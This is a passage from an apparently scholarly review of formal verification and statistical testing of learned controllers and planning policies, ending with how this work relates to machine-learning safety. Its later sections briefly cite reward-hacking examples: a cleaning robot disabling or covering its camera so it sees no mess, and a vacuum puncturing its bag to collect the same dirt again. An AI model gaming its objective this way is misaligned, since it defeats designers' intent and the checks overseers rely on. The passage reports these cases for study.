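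Researchers can also use the languages of model checking before training, to state what the agent should learn. Suppose a robot must visit office 1 and office 2 again and again, forever. In linear temporal logic, or LTL, this is

□◇office1 ∧ □◇office2

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A reward that depends only on the robot's location can't express this well. In the corridor between the offices, the right direction depends on which one the robot visited last.

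Researchers solve this by translating the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the robot's history one step at a time. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, every LTL formula can be translated this way, and this one needs only three states. The automaton changes state when the robot has visited office 1 and again after office 2, then returns to its accepting state and starts over. The robot satisfies the formula if the automaton passes through the accepting state infinitely often. The researcher then combines the automaton with the MDP, so that each combined state records where the robot is and which office comes next. An ordinary learning algorithm can work with these combined states.

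Learning a policy still requires a reward. One point per completed round seems natural but can produce the wrong policy. For example, a robot might be able to complete a round in two minutes by using a door that has a 50% chance of locking it in for good on the first attempt, or in ten minutes by taking a safe detour. In the long run, the door earns 2.5 times as many points on average, because it allows five times as many rounds but works only half the time. However, using the door satisfies the formula with probability 0.5, while taking the detour satisfies it with probability 1.

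In 2019 Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues published a reward that avoids this. After each completed round, the training program ends the run with a small probability, such as 0.01, and gives one point only when it ends the run this way. A robot that keeps completing rounds is certain to earn the point eventually, however slow it is. The door is now worth 0.5 and the detour 1. A robot that gives up after five rounds earns only about 0.05, and a smaller ending probability brings that figure closer to zero. The tool Mungojerrie, which Gross and colleagues compare with their own, trains policies for objectives of this kind.

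In a finite MDP, a standard algorithm such as Q-learning is guaranteed to reach a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability, but only in the limit. It must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the ending probability must be small enough. The threshold depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. If a deep network replaces the table of values, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

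### Why no amount of practice is enough for some formulas

An engineer would prefer a guarantee about a finite amount of training, for example that the policy is probably close to optimal after a million steps. No algorithm can guarantee this in general for formulas about an unlimited future.

Suppose the formula is "never crash" and the robot has two routes to patrol. On route A it crashes with an unknown probability ε at each step. On route B it crashes at the start half the time and is otherwise safe forever. If ε is zero, route A always satisfies the formula, so it is the better choice. If ε is one in 100 million, the robot is certain to crash eventually on route A, so route B is better. Even then, a million practice steps on route A would pass without a crash 99% of the time, so the robot usually couldn't tell from them which route is better.

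Training for longer doesn't help, because for any number of steps there is an MDP with ε so small that the algorithm probably fails. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2022 that this problem affects every LTL formula whose truth is not settled within a fixed number of steps.

Extra assumptions make a guarantee possible. If the robot only has to avoid crashing for 1,000 steps, an ε of one in 100 million adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, so confusing the two cases makes little difference. A known minimum transition probability also helps. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, a million steps without a crash practically rule one out. If an engineer has a model with exact probabilities, as COOL-MC requires, the model checker can evaluate the trained policy directly, however long the training took.

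### Proving that a planner's policy is safe

A planner can take a long time to find actions that reach the goal, and if something unexpected happens, it has to search again. A learned action policy replaces the search with a single run of a network at each step. Action Schema Networks (ASNets), which Sam Toyer and colleagues introduced in 2018, train on small problems of one type and then choose actions in larger problems of the same type. Unlike many problems in machine learning, planning problems start with a written model of every action, which a verifier can use.

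Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, ask whether a policy can reach an unsafe state from any state that satisfies a given starting condition. They assume that no chance is involved, so running the policy once would be enough to check a single starting state. But a short condition can cover too many states to try one by one, and the sampling methods that Hoffmann's group had used before need an explicit list of starting states.

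Software verifiers had long used predicate abstraction for similar problems. A predicate is a simple condition such as x ≥ 5, and the method groups all states that satisfy the same predicates. Suppose a cart stands at a whole-numbered position from 0 to 9 and can move one place forward or back. Position 9 is a pit, and the cart starts at any position from 0 to 4. The predicates x ≥ 5 and x ≥ 9 give three groups: 0 to 4, 5 to 8, and the pit. If the cart could take any action, it could move from each group to the next, so the abstraction would contain a path to the pit.

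Vinzent and Hoffmann keep only the transitions that the policy can take. For each pair of groups and each action, they have a solver search for a state in the first group where the network picks that action and the action leads into the second. If the network moves forward up to position 6 and back from position 7 on, no state in the middle group leads to the pit. The solver finds no such state, so the transition is removed and the policy is safe. Each search involves only one decision by the network, however long the journey is.

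The groups can still be too coarse. For example, a different network might move the cart forward at positions up to 4, back at positions 5 to 7, and forward at 8. A cart that starts between 0 and 4 never gets past 5. But the middle group contains both position 5, which the cart can reach, and position 8, which leads to the pit, so the abstraction includes a path that doesn't exist. Adding the predicate x ≥ 8 separates position 8 from the others and removes the false alarm.

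Most of the searches use Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou treats positions as real numbers, so it might return x = 7.4. The program can then split the search in two, with x at most 7 in one and at least 8 in the other, and repeat this until it finds a whole-number solution or shows that none exists. Or it can accept the fractional answer and keep the transition, which is sound because an extra transition can only cause false alarms.

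Vinzent and Hoffmann tried the method on Racetrack, a standard planning problem in which a car must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The map was 35 by 12 cells, the car had nine possible accelerations, and the networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. In the main experiment they used 30, 50 or 75 predicates and up to 1,000 random starting states. After the first 100 starting states, adding more increased the running time only slightly. Accepting Marabou's imprecise answers saved time and barely changed the number of reachable groups. Beyond a certain point, adding predicates could shrink the search, because the finer groups exclude so much impossible behaviour.

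The experiment measured only how the method scales. The researchers did not report whether any of the cars were safe, and they simplified the problem by checking for walls only at the end of each move. They also chose the predicates by hand, which is hard to do well because useful predicates must separate states in which the network behaves differently.

Marcel Steinmetz joined them for a fuller version in 2022, which tested actual safety properties on a range of planning problems. To be practical, the method needed quick preliminary checks that avoid many slow calls to the solver. In 2023 Vinzent, Siddhant Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice of predicates. Their program starts with a coarse abstraction, examines each path to an unsafe state, and adds predicates if the path is false. A path can be false because the actions do not lead from state to state, or because the network would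 have chosen differently along the way. The second case does not occur in ordinary software verification and needed new techniques. In their experiments, no other approach, including a translation of the problem for nuXmv, a leading general model checker, proved any policy safe. In 2024 a team that included Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann adapted the method to policies made of decision trees.

### Testing a policy when failure may be unavoidable

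For larger problems, testing is often the only option. But a failed test doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is at fault. If a test places a Racetrack car one cell from a wall at full speed, it will crash whatever the policy does. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 that a state should count as a bug only if some other policy would do better from there. With cost measured in steps, the size of the bug in state s is

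cost of the policy from s − lowest possible cost from s

A tester can find the policy's cost by running it. Finding the lowest possible cost requires an oracle, which in software testing means any source of the correct answer. Computing that cost exactly is as hard as optimal planning, which people train policies largely to avoid, so practical oracles compute bounds on it instead.

Suppose a delivery policy takes 14 steps to reach the goal from some state, and a fast planner that doesn't guarantee the shortest plan finds one with 11. This confirms a bug that adds at least 3 steps. Solving a simplified version of the problem, such as one in which trucks never run out of fuel, may show that every plan needs at least 8 steps, so the bug adds at most 6. If the planner finds nothing shorter than 14 steps, the test is inconclusive unless the lower bound is also 14.

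Metamorphic oracles find bugs without planning, by comparing the policy's results in related states. If a truck with 5 units of fuel can deliver its parcels, then a truck with 8 units in the same position can too, by taking the same actions. So if the policy succeeds with 5 units and fails with 8, the second state is a bug. In 2022, Hasan Ferit Eniser, Hoffmann and colleagues used hand-written rules of this kind to test networks trained by reinforcement learning for three simulated games, and found avoidable failures. In 2023, Jan Eisenhut and colleagues derived such comparisons automatically from the description of a planning problem.

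The tester also has to decide which states to try. Steinmetz and colleagues generated states by random walks, steering the walks towards states where the policy did badly or that differed from those already tested. This worked better than unguided walks. On ASNets policies, their tests found many states from which the policy took a needlessly long route or failed to reach a goal that a planner could reach. Eisenhut and colleagues' automatic comparisons found bugs in such policies much faster than search-based oracles, and combining the two did better than either alone in almost all cases.

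A bug in this sense may be harmless, such as a delivery that takes 15 steps instead of 14. A policy can also have no bugs and still be unsafe, if the task makes accidents unavoidable. When outcomes depend on chance, even the best policy sometimes does badly, so a single bad run proves little and the tester has to compare average results over many runs from each state.

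## What can sampling establish about a learned controller?

Statistical model checking lets engineers calculate how many runs they need to tell whether failures come from a bad policy or from chance. It needs only a program that can produce runs, so it works on models far too large for the exact calculations in the previous section. The PRISM manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends it for very large models because the simulator works from the model's written description and never builds the full list of states.

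### How many runs are enough?

Suppose an engineer wants to know the probability p that a car crashes during an approach. A simulator runs n approaches, and the share that end in a crash is the estimate p̂. In 1959 the statistician Okamoto proved that the chance of p̂ landing at least ε above p is at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit holds for landing below p, so the chance of an error in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the engineer tolerates an error probability of δ, solving for n gives

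n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n is 18,445.

The number of runs given by the formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of states, because each run counts as one toss of a coin with an unknown bias. A bigger network only makes each run slower. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, but going from 95% to 99.9% confidence only about doubles it.

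In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) advise against this bound because it requires more runs than necessary. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is based on the exact binomial distribution of the number of crashes and requires at most 9,701 runs for the same precision.

Many tools use worse methods. The textbook interval is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). If none of ten runs crashes, p̂ and the interval's width are both zero, so the formula puts the crash probability at exactly zero. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Five of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs used a sound method, but only two of the ten that choose the number of runs themselves did. PRISM's defaults were unsound in both settings.

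Tools that choose the number of runs themselves often recompute the confidence interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. This is a mistake because it favours samples that give a narrow interval by chance. A confidence sequence avoids the problem because its intervals hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the idea to MDPs.

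Average rewards are harder to estimate than probabilities. If the reward from a single run has no known limit, no method can guarantee how often its confidence intervals will contain the true average, because a very rare run may account for most of that average. In one test by Budde and colleagues, most of the reward came from a rare outcome, and a nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

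### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Often an engineer only needs to know whether a probability is above some threshold. Younes and Simmons (2002) used a sequential test for this in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, one of the papers that founded statistical model checking. The user sets the largest acceptable probability of rejecting a true property (α) and of accepting a false one (β), as well as an indifference region around the threshold where either answer is acceptable.

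Suppose the car must avoid a crash in at least 99% of approaches, and the engineer doesn't mind which answer comes back if the true figure is between 98.5% and 99.5%. After each run, the program updates a ratio:

(probability of the results so far if the figure is 98.5%) / (probability if it is 99.5%)

Each safe run multiplies the ratio by 0.985/0.995, or about 0.99. Each crash multiplies it by 0.015/0.005, or 3. With α and β at 5%, the program rejects the car when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it at 1/19. A car that never crashes passes after 292 runs, and each crash adds about 109 more. Three crashes within the first 37 runs fail it. Estimating the crash probability to within 0.005 with Okamoto's bound would take almost 74,000 runs.

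The number of runs isn't fixed in advance, and it grows as the true probability approaches the threshold. Younes and Simmons also require a time limit in the property, so that every simulated run ends.

### A billion hours without a failure

Sampling cannot practically establish that failures are very rare. A system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). To support a rate below one failure per billion hours at 95% confidence, a test must run without failure for long enough that a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of surviving it. That takes ln(20) × 10⁹ hours, which is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years.

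In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long a tester would wait to see one failure. They assumed a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the sort of target designers set for critical aircraft systems. One copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years. They thought that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

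They also asked whether engineers could find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean test should make an observer believe. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

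t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If failure-free operation is the only evidence, a system has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of surviving the next million is about 0.1%. Higher confidence requires other evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini found to be weak. For example, if a development method has produced ten flawless products out of ten, the same reasoning gives the eleventh a 92% chance of being flawless.

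These papers are about ordinary software, but their arguments treat the program as a black box, so they apply equally to a trained network. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence after a fix has to come from a new period of running without failure. This problem is worse for networks because retraining can change a network's behaviour everywhere, so even less of the old evidence still applies.

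### Making rare failures common

Computers are much faster now, and a simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 machines would cover 3 billion hours in 12.5 days. Looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast simulation has eased the shortage of runs. But they argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are trustworthy. A simulator that omits a fatal situation occurring once in a hundred million hours can't support a claim about a billion hours.

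Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. In the first section's example, the car crashes only when an icy road (one approach in 20) coincides with a late obstacle (one in 1,000). Suppose the simulator makes each condition occur half the time. A quarter of the runs then crash. Each crash counts for only

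(1/20)/(1/2) × (1/1,000)/(1/2) = 0.0002

and 0.25 × 0.0002 gives the true probability, 1 in 20,000. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is under 2% of this figure. Ordinary simulation would need about 67 million runs to do as well.

Ding Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan used this method for what they called accelerated evaluation. They used recorded driving data to model how human drivers cut in front of other cars, then made the risky manoeuvres more frequent. They reported that 1,000 simulated miles exposed an automated car to as much danger as 2 to 20 million ordinary miles.

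The method depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous and how often they occur. If low sun also blinds the car's camera once in 20,000 approaches, and the engineer hasn't thought to make low sun more common in the 10,000 runs, they will probably include no such case. The estimate will then be half the true risk, and its narrow interval will make it look accurate.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the dangerous conditions automatically. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, the collision avoidance system. A learning program controls disturbances such as sensor noise and the other pilot's manoeuvres, and receives a reward for causing a collision. Its score also includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, which penalises unlikely events. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring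 run is the most likely collision. In the braking example, before the collision reward is added, ice with a late obstacle scores −9.9, while five sensor faults in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100, score −23. The search therefore selects the ice. This gives engineers a plausible failure to study, but it doesn't estimate how often the system fails, and a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the system is safe.

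### Deep statistical model checking

A simulator can't run an MDP until something chooses the actions. Statistical model checkers often choose them at random, which reveals little about a trained network. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) let the network choose. At each step, the model checker gets an action from the network, as COOL-MC does. It then samples one next state from the model's probabilities, whereas COOL-MC lists every possible next state.

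They tested the method on Racetrack, the driving game from the previous section, with a slippery road on which each attempt to accelerate or brake has a 20% chance of failing. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For every cell of the map, the tool estimated the probability of crashing, or of reaching the goal, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. They plotted the results as heat maps.

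On the smallest of three maps, the best network crashed with a probability mostly below 0.1. On large parts of the other two, the figure was above 0.5. The heat maps also exposed faults that the usual measure of training progress, the average reward, had hidden:

- Between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs on one map, the average reward rose slightly. But near the start of the track, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25.
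- On a ring-shaped map, a network that always began its training at the starting line learned only the lower route. It had found the goal that way first and never explored the upper half.

Because the model is formal, the team could also compute the best possible result exactly. When they raised the failure rate of the controls to 50%, even an optimal controller sometimes failed to reach the goal. The network matched the optimal controller near the goal but did much worse elsewhere, so the control failures only partly explained its poor results.

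The largest version of the game had almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per cell hardly increased with the size of the map, although each run took longer. The number depended more on how well the network drove. Mediocre networks needed many more runs than those that nearly always crashed or nearly always succeeded. The scaling study still took 158,377 hours of processing, because the team covered every cell of every map.

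If each estimate on a 1,000-cell map has a 95% guarantee, 50 of them could still be off by more than 0.01. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 estimates at once, an engineer can divide δ by 1,000. Okamoto's bound then requires about 53,000 runs per cell, less than three times as many as before.

Sampling doesn't require a formal model. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Zarei, Wang and Pajic, applies it to neural controllers of physical systems because exhaustive methods don't scale to realistic systems. *PyDSMC* (2025), by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, brings statistical model checking to Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning environments. This makes the method much easier to use, but the exact comparison with a perfect driver still requires a formal model.

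*CORE-RL* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound how often a black-box policy fails when noise disturbs it. The bound holds only if the test episodes are independent and follow the same distribution, so it does not apply to an agent that keeps learning between episodes.

### Randomized smoothing

Machine learning researchers have developed a way to get local robustness from samples. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a tight guarantee for randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a new one. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. If the original gives the winning answer on at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, the new classifier gives the same answer for every input within a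 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The reason is that a small shift leaves a cloud of noise mostly overlapping its old position, so an answer that wins easily can't lose its majority at once.

The altered braking network from the first section fails to brake fully in a two-millimetre band around 15.005 metres. With noise of σ = 0.1 metres, at most 0.8% of the noisy copies of a reading land in that band. So the smoothed controller brakes fully even at 15.005 metres, and changing the reading by up to about 0.24 metres cannot alter its decision.

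Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates a lower limit for it with a Clopper–Pearson interval. The smoothed classifier's answer therefore stays the same within distance R with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. This claim needs no assumption about future data, because the noise comes from the engineer's own random number generator. But it covers only the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for every decision. Rare events limit this method too. Even if the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the certified distance is only about 3.8σ.

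Cohen and colleagues certified a large image classifier this way. On 49% of the test images, its answer was correct and provably stable under changes of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 pixel values, shifts each value by about 0.1% of the brightness range.

For a controller, this covers one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues note that such methods rely on restrictive noise assumptions or focus on classification. An attacker who watches a whole run can choose each disturbance in response to what the controller has just done. In 2021 Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi extended the mathematics to such attackers and obtained lower bounds on a policy's total reward, assuming a limit on the total size of the disturbances.

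### Conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. It puts a guaranteed margin of error around the output of any predictor, for example a network that estimates distances from camera images. The common version works like this:

1. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training, and record the predictor's error on each.
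2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a guarantee of 1 − α, take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 cases and a 95% guarantee, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it falls within the margin with probability at least 95%. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 cases.

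The predictor does not have to be accurate, but a poor one gives a wide margin. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Future data therefore have to resemble the calibration data, and the calculation provides no way to check whether they will.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% guarantee is an average over all cases. If 5% of approaches happen at night, a camera system can exceed its margin on every one of them and still meet it.

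### When the controller changes the data

Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy does not face a fixed distribution of inputs, because its actions affect what it sees next. Suppose an engineer calibrates a camera's margin of error while a cautious policy is driving. If a retrained policy then approaches obstacles faster, the images blur and the errors grow. The old margin is no longer guaranteed to hold, even though the camera and the street have not changed.

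Successive camera images within an approach are not exchangeable either. Engineers can instead treat each whole approach as one case and record its largest error, so 999 cases require 999 approaches, however many images each contains. Engineers also have to collect those approaches with the policy they intend to deploy. If the policy's driving depends on the margin, changing the margin changes the policy, and the calibration data are out of date again.

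In 2023, Lars Lindemann and colleagues used conformal prediction to steer robots around moving pedestrians. A predictor estimates where each pedestrian will go, conformal prediction sets a margin of error around each estimate, and the robot stays outside those margins. Their guarantee assumes that the robot's actions do not affect how the pedestrians move, which is false when people step aside for the robot or stop to look at it.

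In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that doesn't need the assumption about future data. It widens the margin after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the chosen 5% for any sequence of data. But the guarantee doesn't cover when the misses occur, so on a long drive they could all fall in the few minutes when somebody is crossing the road.

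### A 99.9 per cent guarantee or a proof?

If a real car completes 2,995 independent test approaches without a crash, the engineer can be 95% confident that its crash probability is at most 0.1%. For a fleet that makes a million approaches a day, that still allows 1,000 crashes a day. A proof over a simplified model allows none, but only in the model. The braking car shows what each can miss:

| Flaw | 2,995 test runs of the real car | Proof over a simple model |
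|---|---|---|
| A two-millimetre band without full braking | probably missed | found |
| Half a second of brake delay, absent from the model | found, if some approaches are fast | missed |
| A crash that needs ice and a late obstacle, 1 in 20,000 | missed with 86% probability | missed, unless the model includes both |
| Pedestrians who behave differently after the tests | missed | found, if the model allows the new behaviour |

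The band is hard to find by driving. At 20 metres per second and ten readings a second, a reading falls inside it about once in 1,000 approaches, and the lapse causes a crash only if the car has almost no room to spare. A verifier finds the band because it checks every distance. The brake delay, however, is easier to find by driving than with a verifier, because the real car includes the delay even if the test driver doesn't know it exists.

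Littlewood and Strigini raised the problem of inaccurate models in 1993. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Without such figures, an engineer can't say whether a proof deserves more or less trust than the 99.9%.

Engineers can also divide the work between proof and sampling. Algebra proves that the model of the toy car, travelling at 20 metres per second, stops in time as long as the camera overestimates the distance by no more than about 16%. If the overestimate stays below 16% throughout 2,995 independent approaches, the engineer can be 95% confident that the camera causes a crash in at most 0.1% of approaches. This takes as many approaches as testing the whole car, but engineers may not have to repeat them if they replace the braking network. A verifier can check the new network against the same requirement, and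 the camera results still count if the new network doesn't change what the camera sees.

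## How has this work related to mainstream machine learning safety?

In the summer of 2016, two groups of researchers each published a list of obstacles to safe learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) takes a machine learning perspective, and three of its six authors were at Google Brain. A month later, Seshia and colleagues at Berkeley published the first version of their paper on verified AI, which starts from formal methods.

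### Two lists of problems

Amodei and colleagues deal with accidents, in which a system does harm that its designers did not intend. They name five problems and illustrate them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
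| Scalable oversight | Learn from crude signals, such as visible dirt, because nobody has time to check its work in detail |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

The five challenges on the Berkeley list follow from what a verifier needs. The first is to model the environment, although in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. The second is to write a specification, and the third is to model a component that may keep learning after the proof. The fourth is to build tools that are fast enough and can return numbers as well as yes-or-no answers. The fifth is to design systems that are correct from the start. A 2022 revision kept these five.

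Both papers discuss safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues suggest letting an agent explore freely inside a region from which it can always recover, and Seshia and colleagues suggest computing such a region in advance. Both groups also worry that conditions may differ from those the designers expected. Amodei and colleagues want the system to recognise unfamiliar inputs, while Seshia and colleagues want it to monitor the assumptions its proof depends on as it runs.

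Seshia and colleagues differ most from Amodei and colleagues in how they treat the system's goal. For Seshia and colleagues, a specification is hard to write, but once written, it is the standard the system must meet. Amodei and colleagues begin with goals that are precise but wrong. If the specification is that the robot's camera never shows a mess, a robot that covers its camera satisfies it, and a sound verifier will prove this. Seshia and colleagues' list of challenges has no real counterpart to reward hacking or scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues say little about how to prove that a solution works. They call an effort to verify an aircraft collision avoidance system impressive, but add that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

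"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also questions whether hand-written safeguards will be enough. A robot helicopter can have a fixed rule to climb when it gets too close to the ground, because its designers know the few things that can go wrong. For an agent that runs a power grid, the list of possible failures is too long for this approach. Shields partly answer this objection because a program works out which actions lead to bad outcomes, but an engineer still has to think of those outcomes and describe them.

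*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real incidents to find what the original descriptions omit. It argues for including the social setting in which a system operates, which the Berkeley list also omits.

### A limit on the average cost

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* divides safe reinforcement learning into three families: methods that adjust the reward, methods that add a cost, and shields. Machine learning researchers have done much of their work on the second, called constrained reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for every step in a danger zone. Training then looks for a policy π that solves this problem:

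maximise E[total reward under π] subject to E[total cost under π] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many runs, and d is a limit that the engineer chooses. A common method puts a price λ on the cost and maximises

total reward − λ × (total cost − d)

The training program raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below.

Suppose a delivery car can take a fast road, which earns 10 points on average but leads to a crash on 2% of trips, or a slow road, which earns 5 points and is safe. Each crash counts as 1 toward the limit d, which is 0.01. The best permitted policy is to choose the road by coin toss before each trip. The car then earns 7.5 points on average and crashes on 1% of trips. An absolute shield would block the fast road every time, and so would a probabilistic shield with a threshold of 1%.

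The example also shows why training can be unstable. The two roads are equally good when λ is 250, since 10 − 0.02 × 250 = 5. The car always takes the fast road when λ is lower and the slow road when it is higher, so training may swing between them. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel damped such swings with a standard feedback controller from control engineering.

A limit on the average cost doesn't restrict how the cost is spread across runs. If a robot may spend an average of 25 steps in danger per 1,000-step run, it can spend 25 in every run, or it can stay safe for 39 runs and spend all of the fortieth in danger. Setting the limit d to zero rules out both in theory, because costs are never negative. In practice, the program estimates the average from a finite number of runs, so it can't distinguish zero from a very small number. The agent may also crash many times before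 it learns to respect the limit, whereas a shield works from the first step.

In one respect, however, the constraint is stricter than a probabilistic shield. The shield checks each action separately, so the risks it permits can add up, as they did in the corridor. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, the average cost is the probability of a crash, so d limits that probability over the whole run.

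In 2019 Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, published Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing these methods. Robots had to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without touching obstacles or entering danger zones. Agents trained without a limit on unsafe steps earned high rewards by ignoring the dangers. Agents trained with an adjustable penalty for unsafe steps mostly kept their average near the limit of 25 per episode, but earned much less reward. Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that in theory nearly satisfies the limit after every update, often exceeded it.

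OpenAI no longer maintains Safety Gym. Its main successor is Safety-Gymnasium, which a group at Peking University released in 2023 with camera inputs, multi-agent tasks and more robots.

The case for constrained reinforcement learning is that an engineer only has to be able to tell when something bad has happened, and doesn't need a model of what causes it. The agent can learn from camera images with the same large networks as in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that shields can handle environments with billions of states but that real applications may need far more. A limit on average cost may be the best protection available when nobody can write a trustworthy model, but it is hard to justify training without the guarantee a good model could provide if one exists.

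### DeepMind's proofs and the turn to language models

For a few years, DeepMind worked on both agendas. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues there divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains the division with a robot vacuum cleaner. If its designers reward it for collecting dirt, it may puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again, which is a specification problem. If it breaks a vase because its training included none, that is a robustness problem. Assurance here is closer to oversight than to proof, and means that people can understand the policy and switch the robot off.

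Pushmeet Kohli's group at DeepMind worked on verification. Sven Gowal led its experiments on training with interval bounds. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham led development of a verifier that puts a penalty weight on each violated constraint, much as λ does above. Any choice of weights gives a valid bound on the network's output, so the program can stop at any time and still return a sound answer.

Jonathan Uesato led a study of rare failures in learned controllers. Random testing can miss such failures completely, and they provide few examples for training a program to predict them. The team trained its predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They used it to choose test situations for the final agent and corrected for this choice when estimating the failure rate. In simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid, the method found failures in minutes to hours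 instead of days. The method is close to the importance sampling described in the previous section, with a network that predicts which conditions are dangerous.

The leading laboratories then put most of their effort into language models, and their safety researchers did the same. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had worked with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind on training agents without a hand-written reward function. People compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour, a network learned to predict their preferences, and the agent learned to behave in ways the network scored highly. In 2022 OpenAI published a version of this method that made GPT-3 better at following instructions.

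Human feedback partly addresses the problem of scalable oversight, but it gives a verifier nothing precise to check, because the goal is itself a neural network trained on people's opinions. Developers therefore rely mainly on evaluations, which test what a model can and will do; red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour; and monitoring of models in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that software safety engineering cannot be enough for AI, because its methods assume that people explicitly programmed the system's control structure.

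Size was another obstacle. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. This is about 1,600 times as many as the largest vision transformer in the 2026 verifier competition, and that transformer was already hard to verify.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In May 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework for applying formal guarantees to powerful AI in general. The group again included researchers from both fields, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Seshia, Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, and Christian Szegedy, whose work had drawn attention to adversarial examples.

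The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of some harm. A verifier then certifies that the AI meets the specification in the world model, and others can check the certificate.

This proposal applies the scheme that Seshia and colleagues described in 2016 to systems much more general than a car's brakes. It also allows for different degrees of rigor. World models, for example, can range from a black-box simulator trained on data to a description proved to follow from the laws of physics.

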